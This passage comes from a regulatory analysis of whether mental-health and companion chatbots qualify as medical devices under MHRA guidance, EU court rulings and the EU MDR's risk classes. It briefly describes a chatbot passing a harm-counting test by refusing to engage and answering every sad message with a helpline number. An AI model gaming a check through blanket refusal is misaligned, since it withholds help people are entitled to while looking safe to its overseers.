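Supporters of device law object that these rules demand paperwork and warnings, whereas device law would require clinical evidence from the manufacturer. Gennari and Palmieri make the same criticism of SB 243, which sets no standard for how well a chatbot must handle a conversation about mental health. An operator could publish a protocol, display every notice and still run a chatbot that worsens users' depression.

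The notices may not achieve much either. In McStay's survey, 77% of teenage users already knew that AI cannot feel, and many of them confided in it anyway. A reminder might help the other 23%, or the 56% who believed that AI companions can genuinely think, but it would not make the chatbot's advice any safer.

One reply is that a product shouldn't have to prove a benefit it doesn't promise. People don't expect a novel or a dating app to relieve depression, and a companion app that offers only conversation could reasonably be required to show instead that it does not cause serious harm. The new rules could work alongside device law, so that every supportive chatbot would have to meet a basic safety duty and those that claim a clinical effect would also need clinical evidence.

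The other reply is that rules based on function can require results. Legislators asked for protocols, but they could have required operators to show, before release and after each major update, how often their chatbots encourage self-harm or confirm a delusion in a standard set of test conversations. OpenAI already runs such tests against its own criteria, and Ostermann and colleagues want open tests that anyone can repeat.

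That would answer much of the objection, but if the test counts only harmful replies, a chatbot can easily pass by refusing to talk. It would get a perfect score by answering every sad message with a helpline number. To prevent this, the test would also have to penalise unhelpful refusals, and its designers would need some evidence of which replies help people.

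## Whether a medical purpose can be inferred when none is stated

Unlike rules based on what a chatbot does, device law starts from the maker's intention, so applying it to a chatbot with no stated medical purpose means finding that purpose in other evidence. Ostermann and colleagues look for it in the chatbot's behaviour, while supporters of exclusion look only at the company's claims. The MHRA's method falls somewhere between the two, and judgments of the EU's Court of Justice limit how far a regulator can go in inferring a medical purpose.

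### The MHRA's test, step by step

Under the MHRA's current guidance on digital mental health technologies (version 1.3), a product has a medical purpose only if it both performs a clinical task and targets a clinical condition or its symptoms.

The list of clinical tasks is long enough that almost any chatbot offered as help with distress would perform at least one of them. Diagnosis includes screening, symptom checking and giving an "indicative" diagnosis. Monitoring includes tracking symptoms and flagging problems. Treatment includes digital cognitive behavioural therapy, an "AI therapist" and psychoeducation (teaching people about a condition and how to cope with it). The list also includes the terms "supports" and "reduces".

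The second half of the test, the clinical condition, excludes more products than the first. The MHRA refers to standard catalogues of diagnoses, such as the World Health Organization's ICD-11, but a manufacturer does not have to name a disorder. An app for "low mood" or worrying meets this condition if its users can be assumed to include people whose symptoms are "diagnosable or clinically relevant". An app that tracks anxiety levels therefore has a medical purpose, but an app that tracks health data to improve an athlete's mental performance does not, although both perform the same task.

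Some products for people without a mental illness also have a medical purpose. An app that improves sleep has one if its maker also claims it can prevent depression. An app that reduces stress in people with epilepsy has one because its users have a diagnosed condition.

The MHRA then asks what the software does with the information it receives, and sorts the possibilities into seven kinds:

| Kind | What the software does | Functionality |
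|---|---|---|
| A | Stores information unchanged | Low |
| B | Passes information on without changing or prioritising it | Low |
| C | Shows fixed content that the user selects, like a chapter of a digital book | Low |
| D | Does a calculation that users can easily check | Low |
| E | Gives an interactive or personalised response | High |
| F | Does a calculation that users cannot easily check | High |
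| G | Uses AI | High |

Software with a medical purpose is a device only if its functionality is high. Ten fixed lessons on coping with depression would therefore not be a device, but a chatbot that gave the same advice in conversation could be. The MHRA applies this distinction even to signing in, treating a fixed form that asks for a name and date of birth as low functionality and a generative chatbot that collects similar details in a welcoming way as high functionality.

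The MHRA treats "AI coach / companion / therapist" as a single function and rates it high because it involves both F and G. Any chatbot built on a language model would get the same rating. Functionality therefore never excludes such a chatbot from being a device, so whether it is one depends entirely on its purpose.

The EU's software guidance, *MDCG 2019-11 Rev 1*, has a similar step. As the MHRA quotes it, the software must do something to data other than storage, archival, communication or simple search. A chatbot that composes a new reply clearly meets this condition. Kind D comes only from British guidance, so a company seeking a CE mark cannot rely on it. This limit could matter for a mood questionnaire attached to a chatbot, but not for the chatbot itself.

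### Signs of a purpose that the maker has not stated

The MHRA lists three signs that a product is for people with clinical symptoms, even if its maker describes it as a wellbeing product.

A medical purpose may be inferred from marketing that points towards medical use, on a website, in an advert or on social media. It may also be inferred when an app uses a standard questionnaire without limiting who can continue. The PHQ-9, for example, has nine questions about the past two weeks, such as how often the person has felt down or slept badly. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more out of 27 indicates at least moderate depression. If an app uses the PHQ-9 and lets people continue whatever their score, its maker can hardly claim that the app is only for people with everyday stress.

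A company could remove this sign by turning away people with high scores, but it would then be refusing those who are most unwell. It could also stop measuring depression altogether. A general-purpose assistant that never measures depression gives no such sign, however many depressed people use it.

The remaining sign of a medical purpose is that an NHS service uses or recommends the product. This is harder to reconcile with the legislation, because both the UK MDR and the EU MDR define intended purpose by information from the manufacturer. A GP's recommendation is not such information unless the company sought it or repeats it in its advertising. The recommendation is weak evidence of what the company intended, though it may be good evidence of how patients use an app.

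The MHRA's Example 6 combines these signs. A manufacturer's website describes a product as support for wellbeing, but its social media posts suggest that the product reduces the risk of developing depression, or primary-care staff regularly recommend it to people with moderate depression, or both. The MHRA infers a medical purpose. It says the manufacturer can have the product regulated as a device, with consistent claims and evidence. Otherwise, the manufacturer should remove every suggestion of mental-health conditions and ensure that professionals do not recommend the product and that nobody uses it for a medical purpose.

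The last part of that second option is very demanding. Deleting a social media post is easy, but to keep people with depression from using a wellbeing app, a company would have to screen its users. Read literally, the advice would also make the developer of a general-purpose assistant responsible for every medical use its customers thought of. A narrower reading is more plausible because the MHRA gives this advice only after finding other signs of a medical purpose.

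### The four products under the test

All four kinds of chatbot have high functionality, so the two questions about purpose decide the result.

| Product | Clinical task? | Clinical condition? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy app for adults with depression | Yes, treatment | Yes, the maker names it | Device |
| Wellbeing chatbot for stress, mood or sleep | Usually | Only if the signs point to clinical symptoms | Depends on the marketing |
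| Companion app for friendship | None claimed | None | Not a device |
| General-purpose assistant | None claimed | None | Not a device |

The MHRA's signs matter most for wellbeing chatbots. A maker can keep such a chatbot outside device law by limiting it to mild symptoms and making sure that no advert contradicts the limit. Slingshot AI launched Ash as an AI built for therapy, and the MHRA lists an "AI therapist" as an example of treatment, so Ash would meet the first half of the test. The second half is less certain, because people see therapists about divorce or problems with a manager as well as about depression. But a company that offers therapy to the general public without excluding anyone should expect some users to be ill, and a regulator could reasonably infer that the product is for them too.

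A companion app falls outside medical-device regulation as long as its maker promises only company. Loneliness is not a diagnosis, and a maker can advertise a friend who is always available without mentioning illness. If the maker advertised relief from social anxiety, the app would fall within the regulation.

Some platforms let users publish their own characters. If a user writes one that poses as a licensed counsellor, the user's description is not automatically the company's. But if the company features that character on its home page or puts it in a "mental health" category, it has arguably made the description part of its own promotional material.

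The closest official comparison for a general-purpose assistant is office equipment. The MHRA's *Borderlines with medical devices and other products in Great Britain* says that a product with many purposes is not normally a device, even if people occasionally use it in a medical setting, unless its manufacturer gives it a specific medical purpose. Its examples include computers, printers and multi-purpose disinfectants. The comparison understates the risk, because an assistant may reply to someone who is thinking of suicide and a printer does not. But the MHRA decides whether a product is a device by what the manufacturer has said it is for, not by how much harm it could do, and the agency used the same criterion in its 2023 statement on language models.

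### What the EU's Court of Justice has decided

*Brain Products* (C-219/11), which the Court decided in 2012, concerned ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Researchers used it to study how people think, and its Dutch maker, BioSemi, said on its website that it was not for diagnosing or treating disease. A competitor, Brain Products, sold similar equipment to clinics and had gone through certification. It argued that BioSemi should have to do the same, because ActiveTwo could be used for diagnosis whatever its marketing said.

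The Court disagreed. Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012) explains that, under the ruling, nobody can require certification of a product that its manufacturer did not conceive for medical use. ActiveTwo was therefore not a medical device, although it behaved very much like a diagnostic machine. The ruling is a serious obstacle to the view that a chatbot is a device simply because it behaves like a therapist.

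The facts were easier than those of a chatbot, because BioSemi's customers mostly used ActiveTwo as the company said they should, on healthy volunteers. The judges did not have to decide what happens when a large share of customers put a product to medical use and the company knows it. Covington noted at the time that the ruling also left unclear what would happen if a company sold an unlabelled product to a hospital for a medical purpose.

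The Court's Advocate General, who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide, had proposed an exception for such evasion. He thought a product that "by its very nature" is clearly intended solely for a medical purpose should count as a device, even if the manufacturer does not describe it as one. Building Better Healthcare's *Court ruling on medical device classification closes regulatory loophole* (2012) attributes this passage to the ruling, but according to Covington, it comes from the Advocate General and the Court did not adopt it.

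Even if courts adopted the exception, the word "solely" would restrict it. It might apply to an app called a "journal" that delivers a course of therapy for depression, but it could not apply to ChatGPT and would rarely apply to a companion app. A general-purpose assistant is also far more flexible than ActiveTwo, which customers assembled from components to suit their own research. According to William Fry's *Advocate General Clarifies Definition of Medical Devices*, the Advocate General also thought that ActiveTwo's "intrinsically flexible nature" made it impossible to certify as a medical device.

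Five years later, in *Snitem* (C-329/16), the Court applied the definition to software. France required drug-prescribing software to have national certification, even if it already had a CE mark. A trade association and Philips France challenged the rule. Philips sold an intensive-care program that compared a patient's data with the drugs a doctor was considering, and warned of excessive doses, dangerous combinations and reasons not to prescribe.

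In its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*, the CJEU held that software with such a function is a medical device in respect of that function, even if it does not act directly on the body. A chatbot can therefore be a device even though it only talks. The court also repeated that use in a medical context is not enough and that the purpose defined by the manufacturer must be specifically medical. Minssen, Mimler and Mak conclude in *When Does Stand-Alone Software Qualify as a Medical Device* that the manufacturer's intended purpose remains the most important factor.

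Under *Snitem*, if a program contains both medical and non-medical modules, only the medical ones need a CE mark, and the manufacturer must identify the boundaries of each module. A general-purpose assistant could therefore contain a medical device without being one as a whole. This rule would suit a separate depression programme inside an assistant, with its own menu entry and instructions. But in ordinary conversation, health questions come up in the middle of other tasks, as OpenAI found with its separate health space, so the manufacturer would have no clear boundary to identify.

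On 2 July 2026 the Court returned to the definition in *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24), this time under the EU MDR. The case concerned blank patient identification wristbands, which the manufacturer had advertised with statistics on medical errors and a reminder that nurses should check for the right patient, medicine, dose, time and route. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) reports that the Court required both that the manufacturer's own information indicate a medical purpose and that the product be objectively capable of serving one. The wristbands met neither requirement, because the adverts presented them only as a way to identify patients and a name badge would have done the same job.

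Most therapy-like chatbots would meet the condition about capability, because they can lead someone through cognitive behavioural therapy exercises, whether or not they do it well. A company would be unlikely to escape device law by arguing that its depression app doesn't work, since one reason for assessing the app is to find out whether it does.

The condition about the manufacturer's information is more important for chatbots, because the Court distinguished statements about a product's use from background that only helps to sell it. By that reasoning, a wellbeing app acquires a medical purpose if its website says the app eases the symptoms of depression, but not if the website only mentions how common depression is. The MHRA treats marketing that "points towards" clinical use as a sign of a medical purpose. This may be wider than the Court's test, so a regulator relying on it under the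 EU MDR in Northern Ireland would need to find a statement about what the app is for.

Osborne Clarke adds that a company cannot take a device outside the EU MDR by removing medical language. If both conditions are necessary, this is true only if other information from the manufacturer still shows a medical purpose. For example, deleting the word "depression" from the home page would not help a company that left it in the app-store description. A company that removed every medical claim and sold the product for something else would have a much stronger case that the MDR does not apply.

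EU rulings after 2020 do not bind courts in Great Britain, but judges there may take them into account. *Brain Products* and *Snitem* carry more weight because they interpret the directive that the UK MDR implemented.

*Brain Products* and *Diagramm Halbach* both began as German unfair-competition disputes, the first between two companies and the second between an industry watchdog and a distributor. The maker of a certified therapy app could try bringing a similar case against the maker of an uncertified wellbeing chatbot that makes similar claims. This may produce a ruling sooner than waiting for regulators, because Gilbert's group found little enforcement.

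### Disclaimers and foreseeable misuse

The MHRA gave its clearest account of disclaimers in its July 2026 guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. Under that guidance, a general disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" does not show that a product is not a device if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, including on websites, in sales presentations or in online adverts.

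One of the MHRA's examples is a product that summarises consultations and lets the doctor ask for "insights", which include possible diagnoses and treatments. The manufacturer says the product only summarises, and an on-screen warning says the insights do not replace ordinary diagnosis. The MHRA still considers the product a medical device, because the manufacturer built the insights feature, mentioned it in sales material and highlighted it in the user interface.

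The attention to the interface could matter for chatbots, many of which display suggested opening messages or a menu of characters. If a company that disclaims any medical purpose included "Help me manage my depression" among the suggestions, that would be the company's own statement about how to use the product. The same message typed by a user unprompted would be evidence only of what that user wanted.

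The MHRA also notes that generative AI can go beyond its stated purpose, with or without prompting. Misuse and unintended outputs do not by themselves create a new intended purpose. But manufacturers should design a product to behave consistently with its stated purpose, and should consider what a reasonable user would expect from its design and presentation. They should reduce the risk of foreseeable misuse through design first and use warnings only as a last resort.

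Under this moderate position, a therapy-like reply does not prove a medical purpose, but a company also cannot rule one out just by adding a line to its terms of service. The position's weakness is that the advice on foreseeable misuse has no legal force for products that are not devices, which the MHRA expressly excludes from the guidance. The maker of a non-device companion app that drifts into therapy therefore breaks no device rule, even if the app is badly designed by the MHRA's standard.

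At the MHRA's workshop on intended purpose on 5 February 2026, some participants felt that where a language model gives definite new information, such as "You have this disease", neither a disclaimer nor the manufacturer's stated intention should be enough to keep it outside device law. They thought qualification should depend on what the product does and the risks it poses. This view goes beyond the definition in the UK MDR. The workshop report records a discussion and is not MHRA policy, so a company or court need not follow it.

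Participants thought that "You may have this disease", by contrast, did not suggest a medical device, because it leaves the decision to the user. This distinction would be a poor rule for chatbots. A developer could satisfy it by training the model to add "may" to every diagnosis, and someone frightened and alone is unlikely to find much comfort in that word. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the MHRA's own guidance, which counts an indicative diagnosis as a clinical task.

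The workshop participants warned against calling a non-clinical tool something like "Clinical Companion", since the name can imply a medical purpose. They also listed verbs that tend to suggest one, including "assess", "screen" and "alleviate", but agreed that no single word is decisive. For example, they thought that telling people to walk 10,000 steps a day, which is ordinary lifestyle advice, could become medical advice when given to patients taking obesity medication.

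They also suggested that companies with products near the boundary publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why their product is not a device and how they prevent it from becoming one. The MHRA would not enforce these statements, but publishing one would commit a company publicly to a particular use and particular safeguards. Anyone could then compare the statement with the company's adverts and the chatbot's replies.

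### An assistant trained to respond to suicidal users

The hardest case is a general-purpose assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, whose developer makes no medical claim but publishes detailed work on how the assistant responds to people thinking of suicide.

One can reasonably argue that such publications reveal a medical purpose. The manufacturer publishes them on its website, which the MHRA treats as a place where companies promote their products. The agency's examples of clinical tasks include detecting and flagging problems, and software that predicts a crisis can qualify without targeting a particular diagnosis. A model trained to recognise suicidal intent and steer the person towards help comes close to that description. Under *Snitem*, one medical function would be enough to bring that function within device law.

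But most of what OpenAI published describes its users or its precautions, not a use for which it offers ChatGPT. An estimate of how many users talk about suicidal plans, for example, does not invite people to discuss such plans with ChatGPT. By the reasoning in *Diagramm Halbach*, a statement can establish a medical purpose only if it concerns the product's intended use.

The MHRA's advice on foreseeable misuse also counts against the inference. If a company should design its product to reduce the risks of such misuse, doing so cannot prove that it intended that use.

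Safety work alone is therefore probably not enough to establish a medical purpose, but little more would be needed. The MHRA gives the example of two products that write identical summaries of a consultation. One is an administrative tool, while the other is a device because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". If OpenAI moved from saying that ChatGPT directs people in crisis to help to saying that it relieves their depression, the legal result would change even if the model stayed the same.

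A new feature could also imply a medical purpose. Suppose a developer offered a setting that warned parents when a teenager's messages suggested suicidal thoughts. Parents would switch it on for that purpose, and the company would have to explain what it was for. The MHRA already treats software as having high functionality if it monitors how someone uses a phone and raises an alarm at signs of a relapse or crisis. The warning feature looks similar and could be a device even if the rest of the assistant were not.

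### What users' own choices can prove

The MHRA writes that a product's documented purpose and functionality can be assessed by checking what typical users understand and "monitoring how a product is actually being used". Someone who thinks ChatGPT is already a device might cite that sentence. The court rulings make it hard to treat use as a purpose in its own right, but use can still be evidence of what the manufacturer intended or communicated.

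Evidence of actual use is strongest against a stated restriction when the company's response to that use suggests it does not take the restriction seriously. Suppose a wellbeing chatbot is officially for mild stress, but the company's own data show that half its regular users score above 15 on the PHQ-9. If the company sees this, changes nothing and keeps advertising to the same people, it is hard to believe the company intends the restriction.

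That argument works only if the developer has stated a restriction that people's use of the product could contradict. The developer of a general-purpose assistant says that the product is for almost anything, which includes a conversation about despair. Even if half of all adults used ChatGPT for mental-health support, that would make the use important to public health, but it would not show that OpenAI had offered ChatGPT as a treatment. Surveys such as Mental Health UK's record what people did, not what the company led them to expect.

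A better test would be to show typical users an app's store page, adverts and opening screen, and ask them what the app is for and who should use it. Researchers could do this cheaply for every product near the boundary. If most people answered that a "wellbeing" chatbot was for treating depression, the company would have conveyed a medical purpose despite its disclaimer. The result would carry some legal weight, because the Court in *Diagramm Halbach* read the manufacturer's information from the recipient's point of view, and the MHRA asks what a reasonable user would expect. Most people would presumably say that ChatGPT is for anything, so it would remain outside device law.

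## Which risk class a supportive chatbot would fall into

If a chatbot counts as a medical device, its risk class determines whether anyone outside the company must examine it before it reaches the public. In Great Britain, a chatbot that treats depression can fall into Class I, where the manufacturer declares its own compliance. Under the EU MDR, the same chatbot needs an independent assessment.

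### Why treatment by conversation is usually Class I in Great Britain

The UK MDR takes its classification rules from the EU's 1993 directive, which treats software as an "active" device, like a machine that runs on electricity. The MHRA considers Rules 9, 10 and 12 the most relevant to mental-health software.

Rule 9 covers therapeutic devices that deliver energy to the body or exchange energy with it. They are Class IIa, or Class IIb if the energy could be hazardous. A headset that treats depression by passing a weak current through the skull comes under this rule, and an app that controls the headset takes the same class. A chatbot on its own delivers no energy, so Rule 9 does not apply to it.

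Rule 10 covers devices for diagnosis and puts software in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis". The MHRA considers that software does this if it makes the diagnosis itself or supplies the decisive information for one, or if its maker claims it can do or support a clinician's diagnostic work. For products that lay people use, even an indicative diagnosis may be enough.

Rule 12 puts all other active devices in Class I.

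A chatbot that guides people through cognitive behavioural therapy after a doctor has diagnosed their depression delivers no energy and makes no diagnosis, so it falls into Class I under Rule 12 of the 1993 directive. It therefore needs no outside assessment, which is odd because software that diagnoses an illness does. Rule 12 is a catch-all, so it applies whether or not anyone has judged therapy software to be low-risk. *A forensic dissection of revised classification Rule 11*, an analysis by the law firm Bristows, explains that most standalone software ended up in Class I under the directive, even if it could significantly affect people's health.

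Limbic Access, the assessment chatbot that predicts which disorder a person may have, is in Class IIa. The MHRA gives a very similar example of a Class IIa product, an unnamed tool that reports the probability of different mental-health conditions and that clinicians rely on when they choose a treatment pathway. A chatbot that then delivered the therapy could be in Class I.

A chatbot built on a language model is harder to keep in Class I because it may output "this sounds like depression" without anyone having planned it. Classification follows the intended purpose, so such a reply does not move the product into Class IIa, but the manufacturer would still need to show that diagnosis is not part of what it offers. Similarly, the MHRA expects the maker of a triage tool who claims Class I to provide evidence before release that clinicians do not treat the output as decisive, and to monitor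 afterwards whether this remains true. The maker could also have the tool prompt clinicians to say what other information they used. That safeguard would not work for someone using a therapy app alone, who may have no other opinion to compare with the chatbot's output.

The MHRA can challenge a Class I declaration after the product is on sale, when people may already have been using it for months. Hardian Health's *Regulation of Digital Mental Health Technologies*, a consultancy's summary of the guidance, reports that the agency has removed some mental-health products from the market because they had not demonstrated compliance, but it does not name them.

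### The EU's rule for software

Rule 11 of the EU MDR was written specifically for software. Software is in Class IIa if it provides information that people use to make diagnostic or therapeutic decisions, in Class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in Class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health. Software that monitors physiological processes is in Class IIa or IIb, and all other software is in Class I.

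The EU's software guidance, MDCG 2019-11, describes all medical software as providing information for decisions. This leaves the maker of a therapy app little room to argue that a breathing exercise is not such information. The MHRA reaches the same conclusion for mental health, saying that "almost all" digital mental health technologies that qualify as devices will be at least Class IIa under the EU MDR.

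Very little software is left for Class I, and the examples given are not much like a chatbot for people in distress. The guidance cites an app that helps people conceive by calculating their fertile days. The June 2025 revision, in the marked-up text published by the industry association Pharma Deutschland, adds an app that turns symbols into speech for people with a communication disorder.

### One therapy app in London, Belfast and Berlin

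Suppose a company makes a therapy app for adults whom a doctor has diagnosed with moderate depression. A chatbot takes every user through the same eight-week course of cognitive behavioural therapy, explaining each exercise in conversation. The company does not claim that the app can diagnose anything.

In Great Britain, the app is in Class I under Rule 12, so no approved body has to review the company's technical file before patients use it.

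In Belfast, the app is at least Class IIa under Rule 11 of the EU MDR, so the company needs a certificate from a notified body. The same certificate allows it to sell the app in Berlin. The software, the illness and the likely harm from a bad reply are the same in each city.

The company may get little benefit from the lighter British classification, Class I, if it sells through an app store that treats the UK as one market, because it then needs the notified body anyway. Class I is more useful for a web-based chatbot or one that the company supplies directly to clinics in England.

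The assessors in Belfast and Berlin may not have long experience of such products. Bristows points out that notified bodies saw little medical software under the old directive, because manufacturers certified most of it themselves, and that they then received a large amount at once under Rule 11.

Small changes to the app could alter its class in either regime:

| What the app does | Great Britain | EU and Northern Ireland |
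|---|---|---|
| Gives every user the same course, after a doctor's diagnosis | I | At least IIa, possibly IIb |
| Reports symptoms to a specialist, who chooses the therapy | IIa if the specialist relies on the report as decisive, otherwise I | IIa |
| Tells users how likely it is that they have depression | IIa | IIb |
| Assesses users' depression and changes the treatment itself | IIa if the assessment counts as direct diagnosis, otherwise I | III |

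The third row also shows how differently the two systems can treat a questionnaire. Under the MHRA's guidance, a PHQ-9 that typical users can easily check has low functionality, so that function is not a device. MDCG 2019-11 puts diagnostic software that scores depression from a patient's symptoms in Class IIb. A company considering both functions would therefore need to know where it planned to sell before deciding whether to include the questionnaire.

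### When a suicidal user would raise the class

MDCG 2019-11 includes a table to help manufacturers apply Rule 11, based on work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators. The table combines the seriousness of the patient's situation with the importance of the software's output to their care. The 2025 revision left the table unchanged.

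| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The difference between "driving" and "informing" care comes from the IMDRF. Software drives care if, for example, it helps with treatment, sorts patients by urgency or identifies early signs of illness. It informs care if it sets out options or gathers information without prompting any immediate or near-term action.

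Under this table, a chatbot intended to counsel people through a suicidal crisis with nobody else involved would be in Class III, because it treats people in a critical situation. Software that detected signs of a crisis and alerted a clinician would be in Class IIb, because it would drive care. A chatbot that only described available treatments for the user to discuss at a later appointment might be in Class IIa. A manufacturer would find it hard to argue that a chatbot merely "informs" a user who is alone at night and asks what to do now.

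Most therapy apps are for depression or anxiety, not for emergencies. Under the guidance, depression is a serious situation, so the eight-week app would be in Class IIb if delivering a course of therapy counts as treatment. The table is only illustrative, though, and a notified body would also have to consider the wording of Rule 11. A company might argue that the app belongs in Class IIa because a bad explanation of a breathing exercise is unlikely to make anyone seriously worse.

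The risk of suicide makes that argument difficult. Suicidal thoughts are a symptom of depression, and the last question of the PHQ-9 is about them. The company can state that its app is not for people in crisis, and that statement would count because classification depends on the intended purpose. But if the app is for moderate depression, the company must expect some users to have suicidal thoughts, even if the instructions exclude people in crisis.

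Interpretations of Rule 11 differ on how likely death must be before software falls into Class III. Bristows reads "may cause" literally, so that any possibility of death is enough, which would put almost every chatbot for depression in Class III. MDCG 2019-11 requires that a decision based on wrong information be "reasonably likely" to cause death. Its own examples fit the second reading much better, because they include software for depression in Classes IIa and IIb. A chatbot is therefore probably not in Class III just because some of its users are suicidal, but it probably is if it is intended to help people during a suicidal crisis.

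Software can also fall into Class III under Rule 22, regardless of any suicide risk. The rule covers therapeutic devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. The usual example is an automated defibrillator, which reads the heart's rhythm and gives a shock if needed. MDCG 2019-11 applies the rule to cognitive therapy software that adapts its treatment of depression to its own diagnostic feedback. If a specialist chooses the therapy instead, the software is Class IIa.

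That example could affect many chatbots built on language models, since the ability to adapt to the user is one of the main reasons to use such a model. A model that only rewords a fixed exercise to suit someone's job or family is hardly diagnosing them. But if it concludes from a week of conversations that the user's depression is getting worse and switches to a different treatment, it closely resembles the software in the example. The 2025 revision gives an app for depression that chooses exercises and videos according to the patient's answers as an example of medical software, but does not assign it a class. Manufacturers will presumably argue that responding to an answer is not the same as making a diagnosis.

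Rule 22 gives companies a strong reason to put a specialist in charge of treatment, which could lower the device's class by two steps. The saving is considerable because class III devices generally need a clinical investigation, with some exceptions, according to COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from the trade association for medical imaging and health IT. But the specialist also costs money and has limited hours, which makes the chatbot less attractive to people who cannot get a therapist.

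If regulators decided that a general-purpose assistant was a device, its class could differ greatly between the EU and Great Britain. In the EU, the strictest applicable rule determines the class, so an intended use in suicidal crises could put the whole assistant in Class III unless its developer could separate that function from the rest. In Great Britain, the same assistant would be in Class IIa if it offered users indicative diagnoses, but could be in Class I if it offered only support. Even if campaigners persuaded a British court that the assistant was a device, its developer might therefore only have to declare that it complied.

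### The proposed new version of Rule 11

The European Commission's December 2025 proposal would rewrite Rule 11 to put software in Class I by default. An official said the aims were to match classes more closely to clinical risk and to avoid unnecessarily high classifications.

Baker McKenzie says in *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) that Rule 11 has put most patient self-management apps in Class IIa, and that the proposed version would allow them in Class I, where they would not need a notified body. But Bristows and COCIR doubt that the change would move much software into Class I.

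The proposed text supports the doubters. It makes Class I the default but lists exceptions for critical, serious and non-serious situations. Software for a disease or condition in a non-serious situation goes into Class IIa, so it is hard to think of any therapy app that would stay in Class I. The eight-week app would remain in Class IIa or IIb, depending on whether the assessor saw a risk of serious deterioration. The proposal replaces "may cause" with "a risk of causing", but Bristows notes that even a very unlikely outcome can be called a risk.

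The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the proposal, with some changes, according to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The final wording could still differ.

COCIR wants the class to depend on whether a health professional oversees the software's output. Without oversight, software would be in Class III for critical situations with a risk of death or irreversible deterioration, Class IIb for serious situations with a risk of serious deterioration, and Class I for non-serious ones. With oversight, software for critical or serious situations would be in Class IIa. COCIR argues that an assessor can check whether a professional reviews an output and can overrule it. Under the Commission's version, it argues, a company can avoid a higher class by writing that its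 software "informs" care instead of "driving" it.

This distinction makes sense for chatbots, because a clinician who reads the conversations may notice a bad reply before the user acts on it. But COCIR's members sell mostly to hospitals, where professional oversight is normal, and its proposal would lower the class of many of their products. The proposal would also let the maker of a chatbot for mild insomnia declare its own compliance throughout the EU, even if the users, some of whom would turn out to have depression, had no contact with a professional.

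In Great Britain, the MHRA says the classification rules for software in the new UK framework are still being developed. The National Commission has already questioned whether self-registration is enough for some Class I products.

### Psychological harm

The older classification rules were written with physical harm in mind. MDCG 2019-11 explains that the EU's versions of Rules 9, 10 and 12 mainly concern energy or substances passing between a device and the body. Under the British rules, a laser can move up a class because its energy is hazardous, but no rule raises the class of a therapeutic chatbot because of the harm its words could do.

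Rule 10 has the same gap. A device that monitors "vital physiological parameters", such as heart performance, breathing or central nervous system activity, is in Class IIb if a change in them could put the patient in immediate danger. Someone who has just decided to end their life is also in immediate danger, but suicidal intent is not a vital physiological parameter, so a chatbot that might fail to recognise it can still be in Class I.

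Rule 11 is an improvement because it covers harm caused by information. The 2025 revision of the guidance describes that harm as resulting from "incorrect, incomplete, or delayed information". That description fits a chatbot that tells a user to stop taking an antidepressant or fails to mention emergency help. In both cases an assessor can identify the mistake, the decision that followed and the possible injury.

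Other harms build up over many conversations. A chatbot may agree with a user's suspicions about her family every evening for three months, until she stops seeing them. Its replies may contain no false statements, and an assessor may find no single decision that led to the harm. Dependence on a chatbot can develop in the same way, even if all its advice is accurate.

It is also unclear how bad psychological harm must be before it counts as a "serious deterioration" of someone's health. A psychotic episode that leads to a hospital stay surely would count, but months of isolation or a decision to give up human therapy are much less certain to. The 2019 guidance said that further advice on the phrase might follow, but the revised text drops that sentence without adding a definition. A notified body could decide for itself that these harms are serious, though two notified bodies might then place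 similar apps in different classes.

### The number of people exposed

The number of users does not affect a device's class under either regime. Both regimes classify a device by what could happen when one person uses it for its intended purpose, so an app with a few thousand users is in the same class as an otherwise identical app with millions.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much this leaves out. Suppose a chatbot gives one harmful reply in every 100,000 conversations and each user has 50 conversations a year.

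| Users | Conversations a year | Harmful replies a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 250,000 | 2.5 |
| 10 million | 500 million | 5,000 |

The risk to each user is the same in both rows, so there is a reasonable case for giving both apps the same class. A patient in a small trial is owed as much protection as a customer of a large company, and regulators do not move a blood-pressure monitor into a higher class because it sells well. If the app helps people, its benefits also grow with the number of users.

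A company can offer a chatbot to ten million people within days, and all of them may be using the same model with the same weakness. Ten million blood-pressure monitors would take longer to make, and a defect may affect only one batch. It makes sense for a regulator with few staff to look more closely at an app that could produce 5,000 harmful replies than at one that could produce two or three.

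Bristows criticises Rule 11 for considering how severe an outcome might be while largely ignoring how likely it is. This is fair, but adding only the probability of harm in a single use could make the problem of scale worse. One harmful reply in 100,000 conversations seems rare enough to justify a lower class, and a company with ten million users would get that lower class just as a company with 5,000 would.

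Lawmakers could also take the number of users into account, but this would be hard under the current process. The manufacturer chooses the class before release, when nobody knows how popular the app will be. A workable rule would probably have to keep the initial class unchanged and require a further independent assessment once the app passed a set number of users.

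## What pre-market assessment could and could not establish

If a chatbot falls into Class IIa or above, an independent assessor reads the manufacturer's evidence before the product goes on sale. Manufacturers usually organise that evidence around international standards. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, the report of a February 2025 workshop on language model errors, lists ISO 13485 for quality management, ISO 14971 for risk management and IEC 62304 for software. The evidence also includes usability tests and a clinical evaluation.

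Nobody outside the manufacturer has to review the technical file for a Class I device before release. Experts advising the AI Airlock noted that nobody verifies even the statement of intended purpose before then (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, 2026).

### What the assessor examines

The quality management system records how a company makes decisions. An assessor can learn from it who may change the chatbot's standing instructions, who reads complaints and whether a clinician has to approve a new exercise. The assessor would find out if nobody was responsible for replies to suicidal users, but could not establish from these records that the replies are good, because a well-organised company can still build a chatbot that replies badly.

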